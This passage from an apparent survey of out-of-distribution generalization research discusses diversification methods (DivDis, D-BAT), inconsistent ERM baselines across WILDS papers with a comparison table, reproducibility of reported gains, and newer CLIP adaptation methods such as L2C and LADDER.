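In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, on data outside WILDS. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck. In training, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a model could learn to read the digit instead of recognizing the vehicle.

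The results depended on how often the digit predicted the correct label in the unlabeled data. DivDis did best when this rate was 50%, and D-BAT, which trains classifiers to disagree as much as possible, did best when it was 0%. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the rate moved away from these values.

Suppose each unlabeled image shows a digit and a vehicle, the vehicle determines the correct label, and the digit predicts that label for 90% of the images. A digit classifier and a vehicle classifier then agree on 90% of the images. DivDis trains its heads to make independent predictions, so it pushes the second head away from the correct rule. Someone with unlabeled slides from a new hospital can't easily tell how often a misleading feature, such as the stain, predicts the correct label.

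The choice of network mattered almost as much. On two sets of photographs, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points below the best, and the best combination differed between the two sets. Accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which combination would work. Training more than two classifiers did not help. Benoit and colleagues also proved that a large set of classifiers can satisfy the disagreement requirement without any of them doing better than chance, so the method needs a network that already tends toward the right rule.

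### Baselines that differ between papers

Small gains are hard to interpret when researchers get different scores for the same baseline. The table lists ERM's scores on new domains from the three papers.

| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues | Bartlett and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 29.7 (ResNet), 33.3 (ConvNeXt) | 32.2 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.53 (both networks) | 0.48 |
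| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | – | 51.0 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 68.5 | 66.6 |

On iWildCam, ERM's scores span 3.6 points, more than ICON's gain of 2.3. On PovertyMap, the two reruns differ by 0.05, more than either new method gained.

Yue and colleagues could not reproduce the published PovertyMap scores for ERM, so they reported their own. Most of their other baselines match the 2021 scores exactly, but the wheat scores do not. They list Noisy Student at 46.8% on wheat, while Sagawa and colleagues give 49.3%. ICON's wheat score is 1.8 points above the 2021 ERM score of 50.5% (1.7). This lead is less certain than the 1.3-point lead in Yue and colleagues' table because the 2021 runs varied more.

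On CivilComments, the size of a reported gain can depend heavily on whether the baseline is copied or rerun. ICON's 68.8% is 2.2 points above the 2021 ERM score but only 0.3 above the ERM score that Bartlett and colleagues got. They attribute their higher baseline partly to chance in choosing when to stop training, since validation accuracy doesn't always track test accuracy. Against the published baseline, Okapi's gain would have been 3.1 points instead of 1.2.

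The failures don't always reproduce either. In 2021, FixMatch scored 0.30 on PovertyMap, far below ERM. When Bartlett and colleagues ran it with a ResNet, it scored 0.53, the same as their ERM. They used different training settings and perhaps different unlabeled images, so at least part of the 2021 failure seems to come from the setup.

RLSbench, a broader rerun that simulates label shift on datasets including FMoW and CivilComments, gives some support to each side. Its source-only models scored better than those in earlier papers, which Garg and colleagues attribute to better augmentation and tuning. Many methods still beat these stronger baselines on images when class proportions stayed similar. For text, source-only training with a correction for class proportions worked best overall. The study did not include Okapi, ICON or DivDis.

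### Newer methods tested on several of the datasets

Some recent papers report scores on several WILDS datasets but use much less unlabeled data or none. *Unified modality separation* (2025) introduces UniMoS++, a method for adapting models such as CLIP, and tests it on iWildCam, Camelyon17 and FMoW. The researchers withheld all target data in these tests and removed the method's pseudo-labeling step, so the scores don't show whether unlabeled images help.

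L2C, which adapts CLIP with a few unlabeled images, was tested on those three datasets and PovertyMap. Chi and colleagues compare it with VDPG, an earlier method for adapting CLIP. L2C led by 5.1 points on iWildCam and 3.1 on FMoW with the smaller version of CLIP, but by only 2.1 and 0.3 with the larger one. The choice of adaptation method seems to matter less when the pretrained model is stronger. Chi and colleagues' PovertyMap scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because their models used only three of the eight image channels.

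Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on FMoW and iWildCam in 2026, taking the unlabeled images from the same test set or camera whose images the model then classified. WILDS 2.0 is stricter and keeps unlabeled target data separate from the test examples. LADDER's setup is realistic for an ecologist who sorts a camera's photographs in one batch, but not for a system that must identify each animal as soon as it is photographed.
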